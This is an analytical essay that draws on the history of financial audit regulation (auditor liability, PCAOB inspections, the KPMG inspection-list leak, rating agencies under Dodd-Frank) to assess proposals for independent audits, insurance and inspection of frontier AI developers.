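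*2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld and Jensen, 2026) also reports that a judge let investors proceed with a suit against KPMG over Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed 14 days after KPMG finished its audit. Deloitte agreed to pay $34 million in another case. The SEC, however, brought no cases against audit firms in 2025, according to the paper. Applefeld and Jensen work for a law firm that represents investors, so they have an interest in investors' suits against auditors.

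### What auditors did when the threat shrank

If liability makes auditors stricter, they should have become more lenient after 1995. Several researchers tested this by studying going-concern warnings, which auditors issue when a company might not survive another year.

Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarises a study of 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After the Act, auditors were less likely to give a warning in their last report before the bankruptcy. Warnings became less common for companies with milder financial problems, where auditors had more room for judgement. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, found the same drop among 694 bankrupt companies, and it was largest at the six biggest audit firms. These firms have the most money for investors to sue for,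 so they probably gained most from the Act.

All these companies went bankrupt, so a warning would have been right. But a frightened auditor may also warn about companies that survive, and a sample of bankrupt companies can't show how many false alarms the Act prevented. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, looked at 1,871 companies in financial trouble, whether or not they failed. Warnings became less common between 1992–93 and 1996–97, and even less common by 1999–2000. But the economy was booming by then, so some auditors may have had good reason for optimism.

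Changes in state law provide a cleaner test, because auditors in other states faced the same economy. California sharply restricted outsiders' right to sue auditors in 1992, and New Jersey did so in 1995. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors then issued fewer warnings about troubled companies in those two states, compared with similar companies elsewhere.

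Some evidence suggests that liability also improves the accounts. The accounting researchers Lee and Mande found in 2003 that discretionary accruals, which depend on managers' estimates, rose at the big firms' clients after the 1995 Act. Barbara Su and her coauthors found that where auditors face a greater risk of lawsuits, their clients produce better financial reports and can borrow more easily, according to the Fox School of Business's *What happens when auditors are sued?*.

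It is therefore fairly clear that auditors respond to the threat of lawsuits, but less clear that they get more things right rather than just give more warnings.

### What rating agencies did when the threat grew

Congress did the opposite with rating agencies. For decades, the agencies had persuaded courts that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security. It also exposed agencies to liability as experts under Section 11 if an issuer included their ratings in its official sales documents.

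Issuers needed an agency's consent to include its ratings in their offering documents, and the agencies refused to give it. For bonds backed by pools of loans, SEC rules required issuers to disclose a rating in those documents if the sale depended on it, so the market for these bonds immediately froze. The SEC suspended its disclosure requirement, and the agencies avoided the new liability. The agencies could withhold consent because issuers needed ratings more than the agencies needed any particular deal.

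Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied ordinary corporate bonds, which the agencies kept rating. They compared ratings from before and after July 2010, up to May 2012, controlling for the economy and the companies' finances. After the Act, the odds that a bond would be rated below investment grade were 1.19 times as high, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high.

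A false warning here means a grade below investment grade for a bond that does not default within a year. Most bonds with such grades survive any given year, so almost any increase in low grades will produce more false warnings. Investors' reactions are better evidence. Before the Act, a downgrade lowered a company's share price by an average of 2.5% and its bond price by 1.0%. Afterwards, the falls were 1.2% and 0.7%. Investors seem to have decided that downgrades now reflected the company's condition less and the agency's fear of lawsuits more.

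A one-sided penalty can have this effect even on an honest agency. Suppose an agency loses $10 million if a bond it graded as safe defaults, and $100,000 in goodwill if it gives a sound bond a low grade. It does best to give the low grade whenever it thinks the chance of default is above about 1%. If the penalty doubles to $20 million, the cutoff falls to about 0.5%, and bonds the agency considers quite different get the same low grade.

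The changes were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Becker and Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P protected their reputations more carefully in those industries, so Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation made the agencies cautious. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, found harm to borrowers too, as companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

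However, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments rose and became more stable after the Act. States almost never default, so an agency risks little by rating them generously. We can't learn much from either result about mortgage securities, where the agencies had been too lenient for years and more caution might have been good.

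The agencies made their biggest payments to settle government lawsuits over the old ratings. In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in a similar settlement. Neither admitted breaking the law.

S&P's penalty alone was above the $1.16 billion threshold in the example, but that threshold is for an auditor protecting one client, and the rating agencies were protecting a whole line of business. The delay also made the penalty cheaper. At a discount rate of 5%, the $1.375 billion S&P paid in 2015 was worth about $890 million in 2006, when managers were deciding how strict to be.

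### The fear of losing another big firm

A fine big enough to deter a large audit firm might also destroy it. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American audit firm, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four firms to audit nearly all the largest companies. Rothenberg notes that people soon worried lawsuits might bring down one of the four. In 2008 a US Treasury committee considered whether to limit auditors' liability, and the European Commission recommended that member states do so.

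Governments' fear of losing another large audit firm weakens the threat of punishment. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade taxes through illegal shelters. Prosecutors, who had seen Andersen collapse after its indictment, let KPMG pay $456 million and avoid a trial. If the four remaining firms know that governments will not risk losing one of them, they only need to fear penalties they can survive.

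Penalties for individual partners avoid this problem, because companies don't run short of auditors when one partner loses a licence or a large part of a pension. They also fall on the person who may gain more from a client than they lose through their share of the firm's loss. But individuals can pay only a small fraction of what investors lose, so these penalties are better at deterring bad audits than at compensating investors.

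An audit firm with a damaged reputation might lose clients even if no court punishes it. Andersen's fall looks like a good test of this, because if investors lost faith in the firm, the shares of its other clients should have fallen. Chaney and Philipich found in 2002 that these shares did fall in the three days after Andersen admitted shredding documents, and that shares of the Houston office's clients fell most. Such losses would give clients a strong reason to leave a disgraced auditor.

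Nelson, Price and Rountree disputed this in 2008, arguing that other news on those days hit industries where Andersen had many clients, such as energy, and could explain the fall. If they are right, investors did not much care which firm had audited a company, and clients left Andersen mainly because an indicted firm might soon be unable to audit them. The legal threat would then explain most of what people attribute to reputation.

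### Catastrophes that an AI auditor could not pay for

An auditor cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once they exceed its assets. This matters far more for AI than for accounts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year after a careful audit and a 1-in-200 chance after a careless one. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, carelessness costs the public an average of

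(0.005 − 0.001) × $10 billion = $40 million a year

An auditor with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so carelessness costs it only $80,000 a year on average. If a careful audit costs $1 million more, the auditor makes more money by being careless and going bankrupt if the disaster comes. Raising the damages to $100 billion would not change its decision.

A big accounting firm that could pay $1 billion would lose $4 million a year on average, so the careful audit would be worth the money. This is a point in favour of large firms as AI auditors, provided they don't put the work in a separate company with few assets.

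Victims might not win such a lawsuit. Investors rely on audit reports, but someone hurt in an AI disaster may never have heard of the auditor. American courts have sometimes let injured people sue those who approved a product. In 1969, a California court allowed a suit by a woman who slipped in new shoes with the Good Housekeeping seal, but she had relied on the seal when she bought them. Someone suing over AI would also have to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm.

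Suing the developer is not easy either. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that AI developers are generally liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in a field this new.

Some proposals would make certified developers even harder to sue. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for private bodies that hold developers to a heightened standard of care. Developers who volunteered would get protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. That protection could persuade companies to accept more scrutiny than any current law requires, and victims could still sue over harm that did not come from misuse.

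But protection from lawsuits also removes the developer's reason to want a strict auditor. Suppose the developer in the example could pay $5 billion in damages and would lose any lawsuit. It would pay, on average, $5 million a year in damages after a careful audit and $25 million after a careless one, so it should be willing to pay an extra $1 million for the careful one. If a certificate blocks all lawsuits, the developer pays no damages in either case and may as well hire the cheapest, least demanding auditor. Victims of a bad audit then couldn't sue the developer, and the auditor wouldn't have enough money to compensate them.

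An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers this kind of protection. Connecticut's pilot program is a compromise. The state may approve up to five verification organisations, and their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

### Letting an insurer hire the auditor

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed in 2002 that companies buy insurance against shareholders' losses from false accounts. The insurer would study the company, offer cover at a set price, and then choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the amount of cover and the price, so investors could see if the insurer had demanded an unusually high premium. An insurer that hired a lenient auditor would have to cover the resulting losses. Scholars have discussed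 the idea for more than twenty years, but it has never become common practice.

An article published first in AI Frontiers and then by the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, makes a similar argument about AI. It objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers under most current proposals, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers stand to lose their own capital if they misjudge the risk.

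In the example, a careful audit lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points and costs an extra $1 million. An insurer would find that worthwhile if its policy covered more than

$1 million / 0.004 = $250 million

A $500 million limit would therefore be enough to make the insurer pay for this audit, even though the policy covers only 5% of the damage. But the insurer would pay at most $2 million a year for further precautions, while the public would benefit from spending up to $40 million. A higher limit would narrow this gap, but insurers are reluctant to risk billions on a single event they barely understand.

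Insurers also have very little data. Six developers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year, would together have one about every 167 years. An insurer could learn from smaller accidents, but these may be a poor guide to large ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks had a similar problem. It took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed the checks they needed to make customers safer as well as charge them for the risk.

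Insurers may still push for audits. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote AI audits, told Fortune that insurers could require one before they cover an AI developer or a company that depends on the developer's models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that a specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to the institute. Brundage said the company values auditing as a way to check compliance with standards the company is writing itself.

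The insurance plan has a related weakness because insurers also have clients to keep. There are only a few frontier developers to insure, so losing one would hurt an insurer's business, and a developer could choose the insurer with the most lenient auditor. A lenient insurer risks its own money, unlike a lenient auditor with few assets, but it collects premiums every year and may never have to pay for a disaster.

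Insurers also want to pay fewer claims, and they can do that without preventing accidents. An employee of the AI Underwriting Company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely protect their customers with legal manoeuvres. Cyber insurance gives reason to worry. The researchers Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers handling a cyberattack often tell technical investigators not to write a full report, because the victims might use it in court. If AI insurers did the same, auditors would lose some of the best evidence about what goes wrong.

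For damage beyond what private insurers can cover, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme. Developers of models above a certain size would pay the government a risk-based fee, and the government would cover the losses. It could then reward safer developers itself instead of relying on insurers to do so. But officials would have to set the fees with the same scarce data, and developers would lobby to keep them low. Trout also acknowledges that some harms, such as human extinction, are too large even for governments to pay for. For those harms, a fee helps only if it changes what developers do beforehand.

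## Does it help to inspect the auditors?

Lawsuits and fines increase the penalty for an auditor that gets caught, and inspections make it more likely to be caught. In the earlier example, going along with false accounts was worth $57.9 million to the auditor, while a 5% chance of losing $500 million was an expected loss of only $25 million. If inspections raised the chance of exposure to 15%, the expected loss would rise to $75 million, and the auditor would do better to refuse.

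Even infrequent inspections could make exposure much more likely. Suppose the auditor covers for the client for seven years, and an inspector who opened the file would notice the problem half the time. Opening one file in 30 each year would raise the overall chance of exposure from 5% to just over 15%.

### From peer review to public inspectors

Before 2002, American accounting firms inspected each other. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes a system that the profession funded and that inspected even the largest firms only once every three years. Critics doubted that the reviewers were independent, and enforcement was weak.

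A congressional report proposed an independent inspector in 1977, but the profession resisted and no inspector was created until after Enron, according to *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member. Only two of the PCAOB's five board members may be certified accountants, and most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. In 2024 its inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 audits.

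The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, the file of evidence behind the opinion. They focus on the parts of the accounts that are most complicated or most likely to be wrong. If they think there is too little evidence, the firm can respond. Any problem it can't explain goes into a public report, and the firm must then do the missing work and change how it handles later audits.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors picked 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging problems picked the other four. Because some picks are random, auditors can't be sure that their work for a low-risk client will go uninspected.

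PCAOB inspectors have only the auditor's file and the company's public statements. They can't question the company's managers or open its books, so they see less than the engineers who back-checked pollution readings in Gujarat. An inspector with that access could have noticed that EY's Wirecard file contained no letter from the bank in Singapore, but could not have known that the cash was missing.

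The public report names the audit firm but not the companies, which appear as "Issuer A" and so on. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them, as it did in 2026 by adding them to two earlier reports.

This secrecy weakens the deterrent calculated above. Suppose an inspector's finding costs the auditor $50 million in extra work, fines and lost business, instead of $500 million. An additional 10% chance of such a finding then adds just $5 million to the expected loss, and the auditor still profits by going along. The finding would have to cost about $329 million to change the auditor's mind. Inspections therefore work only if someone acts on the findings, whether a regulator who can punish the firm or clients who might leave it.

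### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB calls an audit deficient, in the most serious sense, if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to keep errors out of the accounts. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

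| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose mostly risky audits, and the table doesn't show that a third of BDO's clients had false accounts. Over the three years at KPMG, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 31 of the 139 audits they picked for risk (22%) and in five of the 47 others (11%). These are small numbers, but they suggest that the published rate could be well above the rate for an ordinary audit.

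A deficient audit can also reach the right answer, as when an auditor never counts the stock but all of it is there. KPMG's 36 deficient audits led to only two corrections of a company's accounts, and none of the eight in 2025 was found to have an incorrect opinion. But inspectors look at only part of each audit and can't see the company's books, so they will also miss some false accounts.

The deficiency rates may be a better guide to audit quality at small firms than at large ones. Zhang and Gunny found in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* that when the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies at a small auditor, that auditor's clients were more likely to correct their accounts later. The results conflicted for the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

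### Do inspections make audits better?

Within a few years, every American auditor of listed companies came under the PCAOB and many other new rules, so it is hard to know what would have happened without inspections. For comparison, researchers have looked for auditors that the inspectors could not reach or had not yet reached.

Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in internal controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike before the inspections began. The difference appeared both in countries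 with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

Going-concern warnings are the least convincing of these measures. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common measures of audit quality with the PCAOB's own findings on individual audits. Several agreed with those findings, but audits with going-concern warnings were more likely to be deficient. Some auditors may issue a warning to protect themselves when they haven't done enough work. Lamoreaux's evidence on controls and profits does not have this problem.

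Gipper and colleagues (2020) tested whether investors trusted companies' profit figures more once their auditors were subject to inspection. A company's share price moves when it reports higher or lower profits than analysts expected, and it should move further if investors trust the figures. They compared 4,289 companies whose American auditors came under inspection in 2003 and 2004 with 579 foreign companies that also traded in the United States but whose auditors were not yet subject to inspection.

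An earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price by about 3.7% before inspections and about 4.4% afterwards, an increase of roughly a fifth relative to the comparison group. The effect was weak after the PCAOB's limited first inspections and clearer after the full ones. It was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where one would expect it if companies were simply trying harder to look honest after Enron.

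Gipper and colleagues found a similar pattern among clients of small auditors. The PCAOB spread these auditors' first inspections over three years, so the researchers could compare American companies whose auditors had been inspected with other American companies whose auditors had not yet been.

The paper measures what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. It also can't separate inspections from the PCAOB's new standards and penalties, which came with them. Still, together with Lamoreaux's results, it is decent evidence that public oversight did more than peer review had.

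In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that inspections improved audits of internal controls, despite reasons to expect less. The paper cites interviews in which auditors put bad findings down to differences in professional judgement, and evidence that American firms don't lose much business after a bad report.

### How KPMG got hold of the inspection lists

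An inspection deters an auditor only if the auditor doesn't know which files the inspector will open. KPMG had done badly in its inspections, and in 2015 it began hiring people from the PCAOB. One of them brought confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the inspectors planned to review. An employee still at the PCAOB, who hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists of the audits to be inspected.

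Senior people at KPMG used the 2016 list to have the chosen audits reviewed again and the working papers improved before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner was told that her audit was on the list and reported it. The firm told the regulators and dismissed several partners. In June 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because some of its auditors had also cheated on internal training exams.

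If a firm obtains a leaked list of the audits due for inspection, it can repair those files, and it also learns that nobody will inspect the rest that year. The chance that an inspection will expose a problem then falls to almost nothing for every client. Inspectors may have the same motive to please a big firm as auditors have to please a client, since the firm might hire them. A cooling-off period before inspectors can join a firm would help. It would also help to make auditors lock their files before anyone draws up the list, so that a firm that saw it could not improve the evidence.

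### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors also depend on whoever sets their budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced most of its board and named Demetrios Logothetis, formerly of EY, as chairman, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

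The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and its chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. The PCAOB has since adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* notes that the 2026 cut was not drastic for the time, since the SEC had lost 15% of its own staff.

The policy changes may matter more than the money. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

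Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, describes a plan to find audit failures faster and to aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This is a sensible way to spend a smaller budget, but it may delay punishment. An auditor who approves false accounts may do no visible damage for years, and inspections are useful largely because they let regulators punish the auditor before the company collapses.

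The new inspection results have made some people suspicious. The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that EY's improvement was luck at 1 in 6,000. The four reports were also dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and one law firm told them there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The article suggests that the board may have removed some findings, but says this is speculation.

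There are more innocent explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's acting chair had reported improving results in 2025, before Logothetis took over, and inspectors looked at about as many of the four firms' audits as the year before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a rate of 12% for 2020, which is not so far from 8%. The drop at EY is still hard to believe in full. The draft reports would show whether the board softened anything, but the law keeps them secret.

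### What an inspector could do with an AI audit

An inspector of AI auditors could rerun some of an auditor's tests as well as read its files, if the developer kept the tested version of the model for as long as the auditor must keep its records.

A small sample would usually expose widespread carelessness. If a tenth of an auditor's reported results are wrong, rerunning 20 randomly chosen tests would find at least one error about 88% of the time. If only one result in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 18%, and that error may be in the result that matters most. An inspector should therefore choose most tests for their importance and some at random, as the PCAOB does, so that the auditor can't predict which ones will be checked.

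A different result doesn't always mean the auditor made a mistake, because a model can respond differently to the same request. If the auditor saw the model complete a dangerous task in two of 50 attempts and the inspector sees five, the difference could easily be chance. If the inspector sees 20, the auditor should explain the difference.

For interviews and other work that nobody can rerun, the inspector would have to read the working papers, but there may be few of them if developers use their right under the Illinois law to restrict notes and copies. The obvious remedy is to keep the full file on the developer's premises, sealed so that neither side can alter it, and let the inspector read it there. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly argues, about the FRONTIER Act, that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

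There are so few AI developers that an inspector could review every audit every year, so there would be no list of selected audits to leak. The inspector would still have to keep secret which tests it would rerun until the auditor had sealed its file.

The small number of developers makes publishing harder, though. "Issuer A" hides a company among thousands, but readers could probably identify one AI developer out of six from a few details. The inspector might as well name both the auditor and the developer, and leave out only what would help someone misuse or steal a model.

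Suspending an audit firm would be the most serious penalty, and an inspector might hesitate to use it if only three other firms could do the work. The inspector could instead suspend the lead auditor, or bar the firm from taking new clients, as Germany did with EY. Either penalty would let the firm keep auditing the developers it already has as clients.

### Who has the skill and the clearance?

The British AI Security Institute and CAISI are the most likely to have people who could repeat an auditor's work, but an inspector would need a legal right to see the model and the auditor's file, not just a voluntary agreement. Some tests, such as whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, may involve classified information. An inspector without a security clearance could check that the auditor followed a procedure, but not whether the results were right.

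State agencies would probably have to borrow such people or compete for them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. That may be hard, judging by the report's own 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's emergency services office.

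Money is a smaller obstacle. If an inspectorate needed 50 people and spent $500,000 a year on each, including computing, it would cost $25 million a year, or a little over $4 million for each of the six developers in the White House accord. A levy like the PCAOB's could cover it, but the PCAOB's recent history suggests the law should also protect the inspectors' budget and jobs from the government of the day.

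### Accreditation and registers

The profession could do some of this itself. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends a common skills framework for AI auditors, regular competence checks, public registers and a complaints process. Professional bodies would review members' work, publish the results of disciplinary cases and expel the worst offenders. Their membership agreements could also give them the right to see client information, since a reviewer can't judge an audit without seeing what the auditor saw.

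Accreditation is a good way to keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but it does less to stop people who know how and have a reason not to. Accountants had exams, licences and peer review before 2002, and Gujarat's pollution auditors all had certificates. Peer review would be even more awkward among a handful of AI auditors, because they would be reviewing friends, competitors and possible future employers.

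California's register will have similar limits if the state investigates only when it receives a complaint. The register can exclude unqualified firms, and registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so future inspectors will be able to review it. But developers have good reason to complain about harsh auditors and none to complain about lenient ones, and the public may never see the reports. Unless inspectors open files on their own initiative, the state could hear mostly about its strictest auditors.
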